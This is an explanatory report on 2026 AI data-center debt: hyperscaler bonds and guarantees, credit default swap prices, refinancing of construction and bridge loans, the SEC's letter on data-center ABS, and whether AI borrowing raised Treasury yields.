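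Hyperscalers' own bonds are still a small part of the market. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* put them at about 4% of outstanding investment-grade debt, but a third of new bonds with maturities of 30 years or more. Eufinger and Sakasai wrote in July that bonds from the five largest hyperscalers could exceed 5% of the investment-grade index by the end of the year. 杨's *美国AI债务融资史无前例！城堡证券：2028年将超5000亿美元* reported a forecast by Roberts's colleague Jeff Eason that debt for AI chips could add more than another 5% by 2028. Eason thought investors might have to sell other technology, media and telecom bonds to make room for it.

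Investors already hold more debt from each of the largest US banks than from any hyperscaler, so these shares don't prove that investors are close to a limit. On that basis, Goldman calculated that hyperscalers could add another $510 billion of debt. But a comparison of bonds leaves out the leases and guarantees through which hyperscalers support other companies' debt.

### What credit support promises

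A lender to a weak borrower can rely on a stronger company in several ways. The accounting treatment below is typical under US rules, though details vary.

| Form of support | When the stronger company pays | Where it appears in that company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of debt or rent | When the borrower or tenant fails to pay | In the notes, usually with a small liability for the guarantee's estimated value |
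| Long lease | Regularly, once the lease begins | In the notes before the lease begins, then as a liability on the balance sheet |
| Promise to cover a fall in a building's value | When it leaves and the building is worth less than the agreed amount | Mostly in the notes, unless it will probably have to pay |
| Expected rescue | Only if it chooses to | Nowhere |

A large company's backing can also make debt easier to sell. When Broadcom backed the senior part of a chip financing for Anthropic earlier in 2026, banks could trade pieces of it, Yang wrote. In October, banks were selling $42 billion of senior debt from a later $60 billion financing that Broadcom had arranged for Anthropic. Broadcom was also in early talks about a financing for OpenAI.

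An expected rescue is the least reliable form of support. A hyperscaler that needs a site's computing power may decide to save the developer, but lenders can't make it do so. 赵 reports in *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg on October 15 that CoreWeave didn't need financial support from Nvidia. CoreWeave's bonds were falling at the time. Huang was expressing confidence in the company, but his answer offered little reassurance to anyone who had bought its bonds hoping for a rescue.

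### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta supports Hyperion's special-purpose vehicle, which borrowed about $27 billion, with a lease and a guarantee of the Louisiana campus's value. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said it would lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. The guarantee covers the campus's value, up to a cap, if Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation.

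Lenders needed that guarantee because the debt doesn't mature until 2049. The hypothetical figures below show how much of the debt a four-year lease would leave uncovered. They are based on the assumptions that the SPV repays $27 billion at 6.5% interest in 20 equal yearly payments, and that Meta's rent exactly covers those payments.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $2.45 billion |
| Lease liability on Meta's balance sheet at the start, counting four years of rent | $8.4 billion |
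| Debt the SPV still owes after four years | $23.9 billion |
| Value of the campus at that point, if demand has fallen | $15 billion |
| Shortfall for the guarantee to cover | $8.9 billion |

In this example, Meta's balance sheet initially shows less than a third of the debt its promises support. The liability would be larger if Meta were reasonably certain to renew, because it would then have to count the later rent as well. Meta would also list its 20% stake as an investment. It leaves the SPV's debt off its balance sheet, presumably on the grounds that it doesn't control the venture.

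Meta has disclosed the venture, and anyone analyzing its credit can add the obligation back to its debt. But investors who look only at the debt total in its accounts, which leaves the obligation out, will underestimate how much Meta might have to pay.

The Hyperion bonds fell from above par in early July to about 92 cents on the dollar by mid-October. On the 20-year loan in the example, a fall from par to 92 cents would mean buyers wanted a yield about one percentage point higher. Some of the Hyperion bonds' fall probably came from higher government yields, which lower the prices of all long bonds, so it is weak evidence that investors had come to doubt Meta's promises.

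Bonds for other sites with strong tenants fell too. Those for a Georgia project leased to Microsoft traded below 88 cents on the dollar, and those for a Texas project leased to Nvidia traded at about 92, Zhao wrote, citing the Financial Times. Since few investors can have thought Microsoft was likely to default, they may have worried about construction, or wanted a higher yield for holding more debt of the same kind, which would fit Roberts's argument.

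### Obligations that outsiders can't see

Hyperscalers may carry more AI debt exposure than public information shows, according to Mark Habib, who heads digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings. He told reporters on October 19 that some hyperscalers effectively guarantee large developments or back smaller AI companies. Some of the resulting obligations may not appear in company disclosures or in the deals that S&P rates, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), which drew on a Reuters account. S&P had no estimate of the amount of debt involved.

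A company could leave a guarantee unreported without breaking the rules, because companies generally have to disclose only what is material, meaning large enough to matter to their own investors. A promise to cover $1 billion of rent could determine whether a developer's lenders get their money back, but it is about 3% of the cash Meta's operations brought in during one quarter. A hyperscaler with dozens of such promises might describe few of them individually.

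The $822 billion of future leases that PIMCO counted is separate, because hyperscalers had disclosed those commitments in their filings. The total overstates the equivalent debt because it adds up many years of rent without discounting it. If the companies paid the rent evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $570 billion today at a 5% discount rate.

Rating agencies already try to correct for what a balance sheet leaves out. They usually treat lease liabilities as debt, and can add guarantees that a company may have to honor. For example, a company with $60 billion of bonds and yearly earnings of $120 billion before interest, tax and depreciation has a debt-to-earnings ratio of 0.5. Adding $40 billion of lease liabilities raises the ratio to 0.83, and adding $20 billion of guarantees brings it to 1. An agency can make these adjustments only if it knows about the obligations, and it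 has to judge how likely the company is to have to pay on a guarantee. S&P says it is still considering how to treat commitments that resemble debt.

When asked whether the bond sell-off meant that investors saw more risk than S&P did, Habib said the agency saw no major disconnect that required a rating change. Habib thought the main threat to hyperscalers' ratings was that profits would fall short of expectations. Eleven days later, S&P lowered Meta's outlook to negative but left its rating unchanged, which was consistent with Habib's answer.

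### Twenty projects with one backer

An investor can own debt from twenty data centers in twenty states and still depend on one company, if that company backs all of them. In the hypothetical portfolios below, an investor lends $100 million to each of twenty projects. Each backer has a 5% chance of failing within five years, and the investor loses $40 million on every project whose backer fails.

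| | Portfolio A: a different backer for each project | Portfolio B: one backer for all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $40 million | $40 million |
| Chance of losing nothing | 36% | 95% |
| Chance of losing more than $120 million | 1.6% | 5% |
| Chance of losing $800 million | practically zero | 5% |

Both portfolios lose the same amount on average, and Portfolio B will usually do better. But when it does badly, it loses $800 million at once. Buying a twenty-first project with the same backer would increase the possible loss without spreading the risk.

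The table understates Portfolio A's risk because the calculation treats the backers' failures as independent. If all twenty sell AI computing, a fall in demand could cause several to fail at once. Steven Kohlenstein, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, warned in October that investors may not have priced in this kind of link, because the debt comes from different issuers and sectors but depends on the same AI investment cycle.

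Portfolio B may be somewhat safer than it looks, since lenders could recover more from sites that attract new tenants. Lenders also have a reason to accept its concentration. Sarah McDonald of Goldman Sachs said in The New York Times' *Debt Has Entered the A.I. Boom* (2025) that a data center with one hyperscaler tenant has a strong customer on a long lease, while one with thousands of small tenants spreads the risk but mostly has weaker customers on short leases. An investor with a few such loans may reasonably prefer the hyperscaler, but that preference becomes harder to defend as the loans add up.

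In early 2026, investors already demanded wider spreads on data-center bonds that relied on weaker tenants, mainly CoreWeave, than on similarly rated bonds with stronger tenants, according to Octus, a credit research firm.

### What it costs to insure the companies' debt

Prices of credit default swaps (CDS) on the largest technology companies reached records in October. On October 8, five-year protection cost 261 basis points on Oracle and 197 on SpaceX, which was up from about 110 when it listed its shares in June (董, *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了”，“集中度越来越高，最终都受AI周期影响*). The implied chance of default within five years was above 20% for Oracle and about 16% for SpaceX (金融界, *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧*, 2026).

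The best available figures for Broadcom and Nvidia come from an investment blog, a less reliable source. *Credit Default Swaps for Oracle, Broadcom, and Nvidia continue to widen out* (Mark, 2026) gave implied default chances of 12% for Broadcom and about 8% for Nvidia on October 20. The table's prices for both companies are estimates calculated from these chances, using the earlier CoreWeave formula and a 40% recovery rate.

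| Company | Rating | Date in 2026 | Five-year CDS price, basis points | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | one step above junk (S&P) | October 8 | 261 | just over 20% |
| SpaceX | BBB | October 8 | 197 | about 16% |
| Broadcom | investment grade | October 20 | about 155 | 12% |
| Nvidia | investment grade | October 20 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Meta | investment grade, outlook negative from October 30 | week of October 19 | record high | |

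金融界 wrote that prices for companies from Broadcom to SpaceX and Oracle had reached levels more common among junk-rated borrowers. That is roughly right for Oracle. In early 2026, single-B bonds, which are in the middle of the junk range, had an average spread of 292 basis points, according to Octus, and the safest junk bonds normally have narrower spreads. Oracle's 261 basis points would therefore fit a borrower near the top of the junk range. The claim is less clear-cut for SpaceX, but 许 also reported that its bond due in 2056 traded at about 85 cents on the dollar, with a spread close to junk levels.

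The description fits Broadcom less well and Nvidia hardly at all. Even for Oracle, the comparison is approximate, because junk spreads had probably changed by October and CDS prices don't match bond spreads exactly. "Junk" also covers a wide range of credit risk. In mid-October, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about four times as much as insuring Oracle's.

Most of the largest companies had no CDS trading until late 2025, according to a post by the research firm Bespoke that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026). A record CDS price for Meta may therefore be only the highest in about a year. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* reports that trading surged in October as investors sought protection against a reversal in AI. That demand alone could have pushed up prices.

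The price of insuring Broadcom's debt also has to allow for possible future borrowing. 金融界 reported that the company could raise about $600 billion over the next few years to finance computing power. Even a financially healthy company can become riskier to insure if its lenders expect it to borrow or guarantee that much.

The cost of insuring the weaker companies' debt against default kept rising, with new records for both Oracle and SpaceX in late November, according to Duprey (2026) in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record*. *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red*, from The Culled Criterion, a site that uses AI in its writing, put Oracle's cost at 356 basis points on November 30. If that figure is right, it exceeded the average spread on single-B bonds from early 2026 and implied about a 26% chance that Oracle would default within five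 years.

### Why the strongest companies can probably pay

Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole Hyperion debt. Paying the $8.9 billion shortfall in the earlier example would take about 27% of that cash. Meta had a $2.1 billion cash shortfall that quarter after capital spending, but cutting that spending by 10% would have left a surplus of about $1.4 billion.

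Large companies also had no trouble borrowing. They raised tens of billions of dollars the same week Bloomberg reported Roberts's warning. In June, SpaceX attracted almost $89 billion of orders for a $25 billion bond sale and increased the sale by $5 billion, according to Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026). October was harder than June, but Goldman data that 许 cited on October 8 showed investment-grade spreads roughly unchanged since early September, so investors hadn't turned against highly rated companies in general.

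Companies can also raise money by selling shares. SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it listed in June, more than three times what it raised from its bond sale that month. If Meta sold new shares, its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but its lenders would benefit because Meta would never have to repay the money. To raise the same amount after its share price has fallen, a company has to sell more shares, which reduces existing shareholders' ownership further, and that is also when it is most likely to need the money.

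Energy Connects' *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* reported that the large cash balances and low debt of companies such as Meta were reassuring credit investors in the spring. The companies' finances were weaker by the autumn, when three of the four biggest spenders had negative free cash flow. But Meta still has its advertising business and Amazon its retail business, and neither business depends on high prices for AI computing. Hyperscalers can also stop ordering new equipment, whereas a developer can't easily abandon a half-built data center.

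The weakness in this argument is that many promises could come due at once. If demand for AI computing fell, hyperscalers might have to pay for buildings they no longer wanted and cover rent for neoclouds that had run out of money. Analysts at the BIS, which serves central banks, say that trouble in off-balance-sheet vehicles could spread in part through guarantees being called. Banks and insurers would also be affected because they lend to many of the same vehicles.

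A hyperscaler that cut capital spending would protect its own bondholders but could hurt lenders to neoclouds and developers. Those companies would lose future contracts, and some would find it harder to replace customers that left. Meta can therefore be a safe borrower while debt that depends on continued growth in Meta's spending becomes riskier.

### Why Oracle is different

Oracle has much less room to absorb losses than Meta, Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft. Eufinger and Sakasai reported that Oracle's projected capital spending for 2026 was about twice its operating cash flow. Oracle therefore has to cover about half of that spending with money from lenders, shareholders, customers or its savings.

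About $56 billion of other companies' loans for sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico depend on rent from Oracle. Oracle in turn depends on OpenAI, which still needs investors' money. Bonds for another Oracle site, in Michigan, had fallen from par to 87 cents on the dollar by mid-October, Zhao reported.

One more downgrade by S&P would cut its rating of Oracle to junk. Many funds and indexes combine ratings from several agencies, so if enough of those ratings fell, some investors would have to sell Oracle's bonds or stop buying them. Debt that relies on Oracle's rent could also be downgraded, which would cause losses on several projects at once.

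In October, Oracle was discussing a way to get Nvidia chips without borrowing more in its own name. 董, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Apollo and Goldman Sachs would help set up a separate company, funded by outside investors, to buy the chips and lease them to Oracle. Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $50 billion to $60 billion. This could keep some debt off Oracle's balance sheet, but the outside investors would still depend on Oracle for their payments, so it would do little for investors who already held as much Oracle risk as they wanted.

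## How the loans are to be refinanced when they fall due

A data-center owner whose tenant pays on time may still be unable to repay its loan when it falls due, because the rent may comfortably cover the interest but not the principal. Many developers expect to repay the loan by borrowing again, on longer and cheaper terms, once the site is running.

### Why the first loan is short

Construction lenders want to be repaid within a few years so they can lend to the next project, and developers expect cheaper debt once a tenant has moved in. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) lists refinancing construction loans as one use of data-center asset-backed securities.

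The developer therefore commits to a refinancing date without knowing what interest rates will be then. If it planned in early 2026 to refinance a $600 million construction loan at 5% and had to pay 7%, its interest bill would be $12 million a year higher than expected.

The longer loan usually has to be refinanced too. Callahan says many data-center ABS have an anticipated repayment date, after which the terms push the owner to refinance or pay down the debt. CMBS investors get less of their principal back before the bonds mature, so they depend more on the building's value at maturity.

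### Nebius's 364-day loan

A bridge loan is a short loan that the borrower intends to replace with a longer one. On October 17, 2026, for example, Nebius signed a $3.5 billion bridge loan from Citi to pay for chips and data centers. It falls due on October 16, 2027. *Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms from Nebius's filings. The margin starts at 2.75 percentage points over SOFR and rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days, up to 3.5 points. Nebius can repay early without a penalty.

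The rising margin gives Nebius only a small reason to refinance early. If it borrowed the full amount from the first day to the last, the increases would add about $13 million to an interest bill of roughly $270 million, assuming a benchmark rate of 4.5%. The due date matters much more, because the loan is secured on substantially all the assets of Nebius and two subsidiaries. Nebius could lose most of its business if it defaulted, while a developer that defaults on an SPV's loan may lose one site.

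Nebius might replace part of the bridge loan with debt like the $775 million it borrowed earlier. That debt runs until October 2030 and cost 2.5 percentage points over SOFR, less than the bridge loan's opening margin. It was secured on chips that were already running and on payments from an investment-grade customer. Nebius had more than $40 billion of other contracted revenue from such customers, including Microsoft and Meta, and expected to borrow against more of its contracts.

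But the bridge loan is four and a half times as large, and Nebius would have to get enough chips running in time to support new loans. In November it also listed customer prepayments, corporate debt, share sales and its own cash as possible sources of repayment. As of November 26, when Sean wrote, Nebius had not announced a replacement for the loan or disclosed how much it had drawn. Its shares fell 7.3% on the day it announced the deal but were up 90% for the year, according to Dow Jones' *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026).

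### Moody's warning about 2027 to 2029

On October 27, Moody's warned of a wave of loans falling due from 2027 to 2029. It also expected five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to make nearly $1 trillion of capital expenditures in 2027, and found that 17% of 607 borrowers were deferring cash interest. 财新网's *穆迪：私募信贷对接AI融资，哪些风险点值得关注* (2026) explains that the 607 are companies without public credit ratings whose loans are held by CLOs that lend to mid-sized businesses. Some may sell technology, but the group represents private credit in general, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how many AI borrowers are struggling to pay interest.

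The 17% comes to about 103 companies. A borrower that defers interest usually adds it to the debt, which is called payment in kind. A company that owes $100 million at 11% and pays no interest for three years will owe about $137 million. Moody's put the group's default rate at 5.8% for the 12 months to June 2026, or about 35 companies.

Deferred interest would also be a weaker warning sign among AI developers. An established company that stops paying cash interest is often short of money, but a data center under construction earns no rent yet, so its lenders expect to add interest to the loan or take it from a reserve. Lenders in general have become less willing to allow deferral. The share of new private-credit deals that permit it fell from 25% in the last quarter of 2025 to 13.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to debtserious.

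Older borrowers also owe most of the debt that is coming due. Private lenders made many of these loans between 2020 and 2022, and Moody's worries that the companies will have to refinance at much higher rates than in 2021. Private loans usually have floating rates, so many of these companies already pay more. They still have to convince a lender that they can carry the debt for several more years.

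Only the $1 trillion figure covers AI companies, and it is a forecast of spending, much of which hyperscalers will pay for from their own cash flow. Moody's treated AI as a separate and growing source of demand for private capital and noted that investment-grade customers, long contracts or guarantees often support the loans.

Much of the AI debt sold in 2026 falls due after 2029. The five-year bonds from Black Pearl and CleanSpark mature in 2031. Volta's chip loan and CoreWeave's March loan mature in 2032, though CoreWeave has to repay much of its loan sooner. Nebius's bridge loan is an exception, as was the $7.5 billion that CoreWeave owed within 12 months of June 2026.

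Construction loans are probably the largest exception. As construction ends, the owners of Oracle's sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico may try to replace more than $56 billion of loans in 2027 and 2028, when companies that borrowed in 2020 to 2022 are also trying to refinance.

### Why ABS became harder to use

Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds rose from below 5% in early 2026 to nearly 7% by October. Morgan Stanley's Carolyn Campbell said such bonds become much harder to issue when borrowing costs approach 8%, 金融界 reported. Long leases often fix the rent, so an owner can't raise it to cover the higher interest.

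Higher government yields probably account for most of the increase, as they do for technology companies' bonds. But investment-grade technology bonds yielded only about 6% on average in late October. If the maturities are similar, investors wanted a higher yield from a top-rated data-center bond than from an average technology company's bond, perhaps because data-center bonds are harder to trade or because investors already owned enough data-center debt.

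The market for data-center bonds is still open. In July, the investment manager Cloud Capital sold $520 million of AAA-rated bonds from a new trust (Cloud Capital, 2026). But by October, combined issuance of data-center ABS and CMBS had barely matched the 2025 pace, even though developers had far more construction loans to replace. ABS alone may have done better. In August, *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026) reported that issuance was on pace to beat 2025's record of $15.5 billion.

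Even a record year of bond issuance would be small compared with the loans that need refinancing. Callahan cites a Barclays estimate of $61 billion for all outstanding data-center ABS and CMBS, only slightly more than the construction loans on Oracle's three sites. Barclays also considered a scenario in which the market reaches $180 billion by the end of 2028. That would require growth of almost $50 billion a year from mid-2026, well above the 2026 pace even before counting bonds that only replace older ones.

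### The SEC letter on data-center ABS

Developers got some help from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress and regulators introduced rules for asset-backed securities (ABS) after the 2008 financial crisis. In a letter dated July 29, SEC staff agreed that the data-center bonds described by the law firm Latham & Watkins aren't ABS under the law that defines which deals those rules cover. The firm had asked for the letter six days earlier. News reports in August described the decision as an exemption for data-center ABS.

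The legal definition requires a "self-liquidating" financial asset, one that turns into cash within a limited time. A car loan qualifies because it ends once the driver has repaid it. Latham argued that a data center doesn't, because the issuer still owns a working building after it has repaid the bonds. A CMBS on the same building is still covered, since its issuer owns a mortgage, which is a financial asset.

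Three main requirements no longer apply to the bonds covered by the letter. Sponsors, the companies that set up the deals, don't have to keep 5% of the credit risk. A ban on certain conflicts of interest, such as betting against the bonds, no longer applies. Issuers don't have to publish certain information, including findings from outside due-diligence reports five business days before the first sale. Laws against fraud still apply.

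Supporters argue that the rules added cost without much protection. Latham says sponsors typically keep at least 30% of the risk, six times the minimum. Kevin Fingeret, a partner at the firm, told Trapanick and Carpenter that the deals couldn't get strong credit ratings otherwise, and that the rules had forced some sponsors into ownership structures they didn't want. Latham has advised on nearly all of these deals since 2018 and benefits if there are more of them, but the argument about ratings is plausible, because bond buyers and rating agencies can insist on a large equity cushion even if the law doesn't require one.

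中财网's *AI数据中心债监管意外松绑 401k投资风险悄然上升* (2026) argues against the change because investors now depend on issuers' willingness to keep a stake, disclose what they know and avoid conflicts of interest, and because many American retirement accounts own some of the bonds through funds. The market is small, so a diversified fund is unlikely to lose much on it. The loss of information is a better objection, because Democratic senators had already complained in January about "complex and opaque" AI debt, according to Bloomberg News' *Bessent Urged by Warren to Probe ‘Opaque’ Data Center Financings* (2026).

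The 30% stake addresses only part of the concern about risk. Equity absorbs losses before bondholders do, whoever owns it. The retention rule was also meant to make the company that chose the buildings and arranged the deal lose money if they performed badly. Without the rule, a sponsor can sell its stake more freely. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) reported lawyers' view that sponsors could hold less equity.

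That may happen slowly. *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS* (Cuthbertson, 2026) points out that some existing deals go into default if the sponsor's subsidiary gives up any of its ownership. Older trusts may also have the rules written into their contracts, which they would have to amend before selling new bonds on looser terms.

The letter may help least with the largest AI sites. It has no legal force and covers only deals like those Latham described, in which an operator actively manages the buildings and finds customers. Cuthbertson notes that a site with one hyperscaler on a long lease might be different, because most of its income, and perhaps its value, comes from that lease. The law lists leases among financial assets. The letter also doesn't change what investors charge. More than two months after the staff published it, yields were still close to 7%.

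### An example with $1 billion of debt

Suppose the owner of a finished data center owes $1 billion and earns $90 million a year after running costs. The whole debt falls due, and the owner wants to replace it with a new interest-only loan. The last column assumes that the new lender requires income of at least 1.2 times the interest.

| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Income divided by interest | Largest new loan |
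|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $60 million | 1.5 | $1.25 billion |
| 7% | $70 million | 1.3 | $1.07 billion |
| 8% | $80 million | 1.1 | $938 million |
| 9% | $90 million | 1.0 | $833 million |
| 11% | $110 million | 0.8 | $682 million |

Even though the tenant has paid its rent in full, whether the owner can replace the full loan depends on the new interest rate. At 7% the owner can, but at 8% it is $62 million short, which fits Campbell's remark about how hard ABS are to issue near that rate. At 11%, close to what some riskier AI borrowers faced in October, the rent doesn't cover the interest.

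Higher rates can also reduce the building's value. If buyers want a yearly income of 6% of the price, they will pay $1.5 billion, and a lender willing to finance 70% of the value would offer $1.05 billion. If they want 7.5%, the price falls to $1.2 billion and the loan to $840 million. The owner would then be $160 million short even at an interest rate of 7%.

### Ways to close the gap

The owner could put in more equity. To refinance at 11%, it would need $318 million of its own money to cut the debt to $682 million. Interest would then take $75 million of the $90 million, leaving $15 million a year. That is a return of about 4.7% on the new money, less than a Treasury bond paid in October. The owner might still do it to avoid losing the building, if it could find the money. Like Firmus, the AI infrastructure companies Elice and Nscale had run into trouble with share listings by late October,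 金融界 reported.

Repaying some of the debt earlier would have reduced the problem. If the owner had borrowed the $1 billion at 6% five years before and used all its income for interest and principal, it would owe about $831 million when the loan fell due. It could refinance that amount at 9% and still meet the lender's test, but at 11% its income would fall just short of the interest. The owner would have received nothing for those five years, so developers usually agree to such terms only when lenders insist, as CleanSpark's did.

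Lenders can also extend the loan. Outside AI infrastructure, UBS gave the software company ION another 12 months on a $460 million credit line, according to debtserious. If the lender in our earlier example agreed to two more years at 7%, the owner could pay the interest and wait for rates to fall. But if the lender charged 11% and added the unpaid interest to the loan, the debt would reach about $1.07 billion after three years.

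An extension also ties up money that the lender expected to use elsewhere. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its limit for the industry and that selling debt or passing on its risk could take five months, according to 金融界. A bank in that position may prefer partial repayment now to a longer loan at a higher interest rate.

A sponsor or another strong company could pay the $20 million of interest that the rent doesn't cover at 11%, or guarantee the new loan so that lenders accept a lower rate. A guarantee that cut the rate to 7% would save $40 million a year and remove the need for new equity. It would also increase the guarantor's obligations and lenders' exposure to that company.

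If none of this works, the owner can sell. A price of $1 billion gives the buyer an income of 9% a year and repays the lenders in full, but leaves the owner with nothing. A buyer that wants 10% will pay only $900 million, so the lenders lose $100 million unless someone else makes up the difference. Lenders that expect such a price have a reason to extend the loan instead, at least while the tenant is paying and has many years left on its lease.

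## Whether AI borrowing crowds out other borrowers

Data-center owners could refinance more easily if interest rates fell across the economy, but AI companies' own borrowing may be helping to keep rates high. Economists call it crowding out when one group's borrowing raises the cost of funds for others or leaves less for them to borrow. In the textbook case, government deficits make loans more expensive for companies. In 2026, investors began to talk about "reverse" crowding out, in which technology companies' borrowing raises the government's borrowing costs.

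AI borrowing could crowd out other borrowers in three ways. It may raise yields on government bonds, which would make almost all borrowing more expensive. It may widen the spreads that companies outside AI pay over government yields. Or the strongest AI companies may borrow money that would otherwise have gone to neoclouds and developers.

### What Warsh and Slok said

Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, said on September 16 that hyperscalers' borrowing was one reason government yields had risen. The Fed raised its benchmark rate by a quarter point to 3.75–4% that day, and the ten-year Treasury yield had just reached 5%. When a reporter asked why, Warsh also cited a stronger economy and the Iran war's effect on fuel prices. "The competition for capital is real," he said, adding that it "partly explains the increase in yields" (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part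 of why borrowing costs are up*). He said his list was incomplete. It left out the federal deficit, the cause bond investors name most often, perhaps because he believes the Fed should leave fiscal policy to Congress.

On October 28, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh disagreed with investors who expect such high returns from AI that they think financing costs hardly matter. He cited wider spreads on some assets as a sign that investors were becoming more selective (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*). Greater selectivity isn't necessarily evidence of crowding out, because an investor with plenty of cash may also turn down a weak project.

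Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, told CNBC on October 23 that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure. According to Osmonbekov, Slok's reason was that AI companies have to compete with governments borrowing to cover their deficits. Warsh had described the effect in the other direction, with AI companies raising the government's costs. Both can be right, because an investor who buys one borrower's bonds has less money for the other's.

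Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations put most of the blame on the government. In Patterson and Mallaby's podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, he argued that federal deficits were raising interest rates for companies and hurting AI development. He called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's suggestion that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds "back to front".

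Slok's "shortage" is best understood as higher borrowing costs. Four weeks after the interview, Apollo found plenty of buyers for SpaceX's chip financing, but SpaceX pays about 8.28% interest. Apollo earns money by financing AI companies, so it benefits if borrowers believe capital is scarce.

### Why new long bonds have to offer more

Pension funds and insurers buy many of the longest bonds because they owe money to pensioners and policyholders decades from now, but the amount they can invest this way is limited. In 2025 and 2026, hyperscalers sold 41% of their bonds at maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for a broad US corporate index, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*. When Amazon sells $5 billion of 30-year bonds, it competes with the Treasury for those buyers.

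Long bonds also carry more interest-rate risk. If yields rise from 5% to 5.1%, a ten-year bond loses about 0.8% of its value and a 30-year bond about 1.5%. Investors who buy Amazon's $5 billion therefore take on about as much of this risk as buyers of $10 billion of ten-year bonds.

In a simplified market, investors will hold $100 billion of long bonds at a yield of 5%, and another $10 billion for every extra 0.1 percentage points of yield. Governments and ordinary companies already supply the $100 billion. If AI companies add $20 billion and investors consider all the bonds interchangeable, everyone's yield rises to 5.2%. But if investors limit how much of any one AI company's debt they hold, AI companies bear most of the increase through wider spreads.

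Real investors are somewhere in between. Mallaby cited a Meta bond with a duration of about four years that paid only 0.41 percentage points more than a similar Treasury, which makes it a close substitute. Meta's bond due in 2066 paid 1.4 to 1.8 points more than the 30-year Treasury. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that AI bonds compete less directly with Treasuries as their spreads widen, although enough new debt could still raise all yields.

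AI borrowing can also add to the interest-rate risk investors bear without a bond sale. A data-center owner with a floating-rate private loan can use a swap, a contract in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. The other party to the swap then bears a risk similar to that of owning a long bond. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) reports market estimates that such swaps may have added as much risk as $50 billion of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025. Banks usually do the opposite and swap their own fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt. So if hyperscalers' bonds replace banks' bonds, investors must absorb more interest-rate risk even when total bond sales don't change.

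### How AI debt compares with government borrowing

Patterson and Mallaby put the Treasury's marketable debt at almost $32 trillion and the yearly deficit at about $2 trillion. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, cites the market strategist Ed Yardeni for the corporate total below. The AI figures are from Morgan Stanley.

| Debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Marketable US Treasury debt outstanding | almost $32 trillion |
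| US federal deficit, per year | about $2 trillion |
| US investment-grade corporate bonds sold, January to July 2026 | about $1.7 trillion |
| AI-related debt sold worldwide, January to September 2026 | $466 billion |
| Six large technology companies' dollar bonds, January to September 2026 | about $182 billion |

With a deficit of $2 trillion a year, the government had to borrow about $1.5 trillion over nine months to cover it. The six companies' dollar bonds equaled about 12% of that. The share is similar after adjusting for interest-rate risk: De Vere and colleagues estimated that $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026 would add up to an eighth as much risk as the Treasury's sales. That is enough to affect yields, but it is unlikely to matter more than the deficit.

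### Whether AI debt raised Treasury yields

Yardeni argues that AI borrowing crowded out other borrowers. Heavy corporate borrowing would normally widen spreads, but spreads on AI-related bonds had barely moved by late August. Yardeni concluded that the borrowing had pushed up Treasury yields instead, because money that went into corporate bonds wasn't available for Treasuries. Private foreign investors had also bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries, net of sales, over the previous year. But the deficit or the Fed could also have pushed up Treasury yields while spreads stayed narrow.

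Data on investors' holdings partly support Yardeni. Banks and broker-dealers cut their holdings of long Treasuries by 12% in 2026 and increased their investment-grade corporate holdings by 9%, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*. Since April, the Treasury has also paid slightly higher yields at its 30-year auctions than traders expected just beforehand. But demand at auctions remained within its historical range, and investment managers increased their Treasury holdings by more than 50% from a smaller base. Research by the Swiss bank Julius Baer, cited by Pound Sterling Live, also found no difficulty absorbing supply at Treasury auctions.

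The timing is harder to reconcile with Yardeni's argument. AI debt issuance fell steeply after June, and hyperscalers had paused their US bond sales in September when Warsh blamed their borrowing. Yet long Treasury yields rose over the summer and into early October. If new AI bonds were the main cause, the rise should have slowed. But investors may have been reacting to the bonds they expected in 2027, so AI debt could still have played a part.

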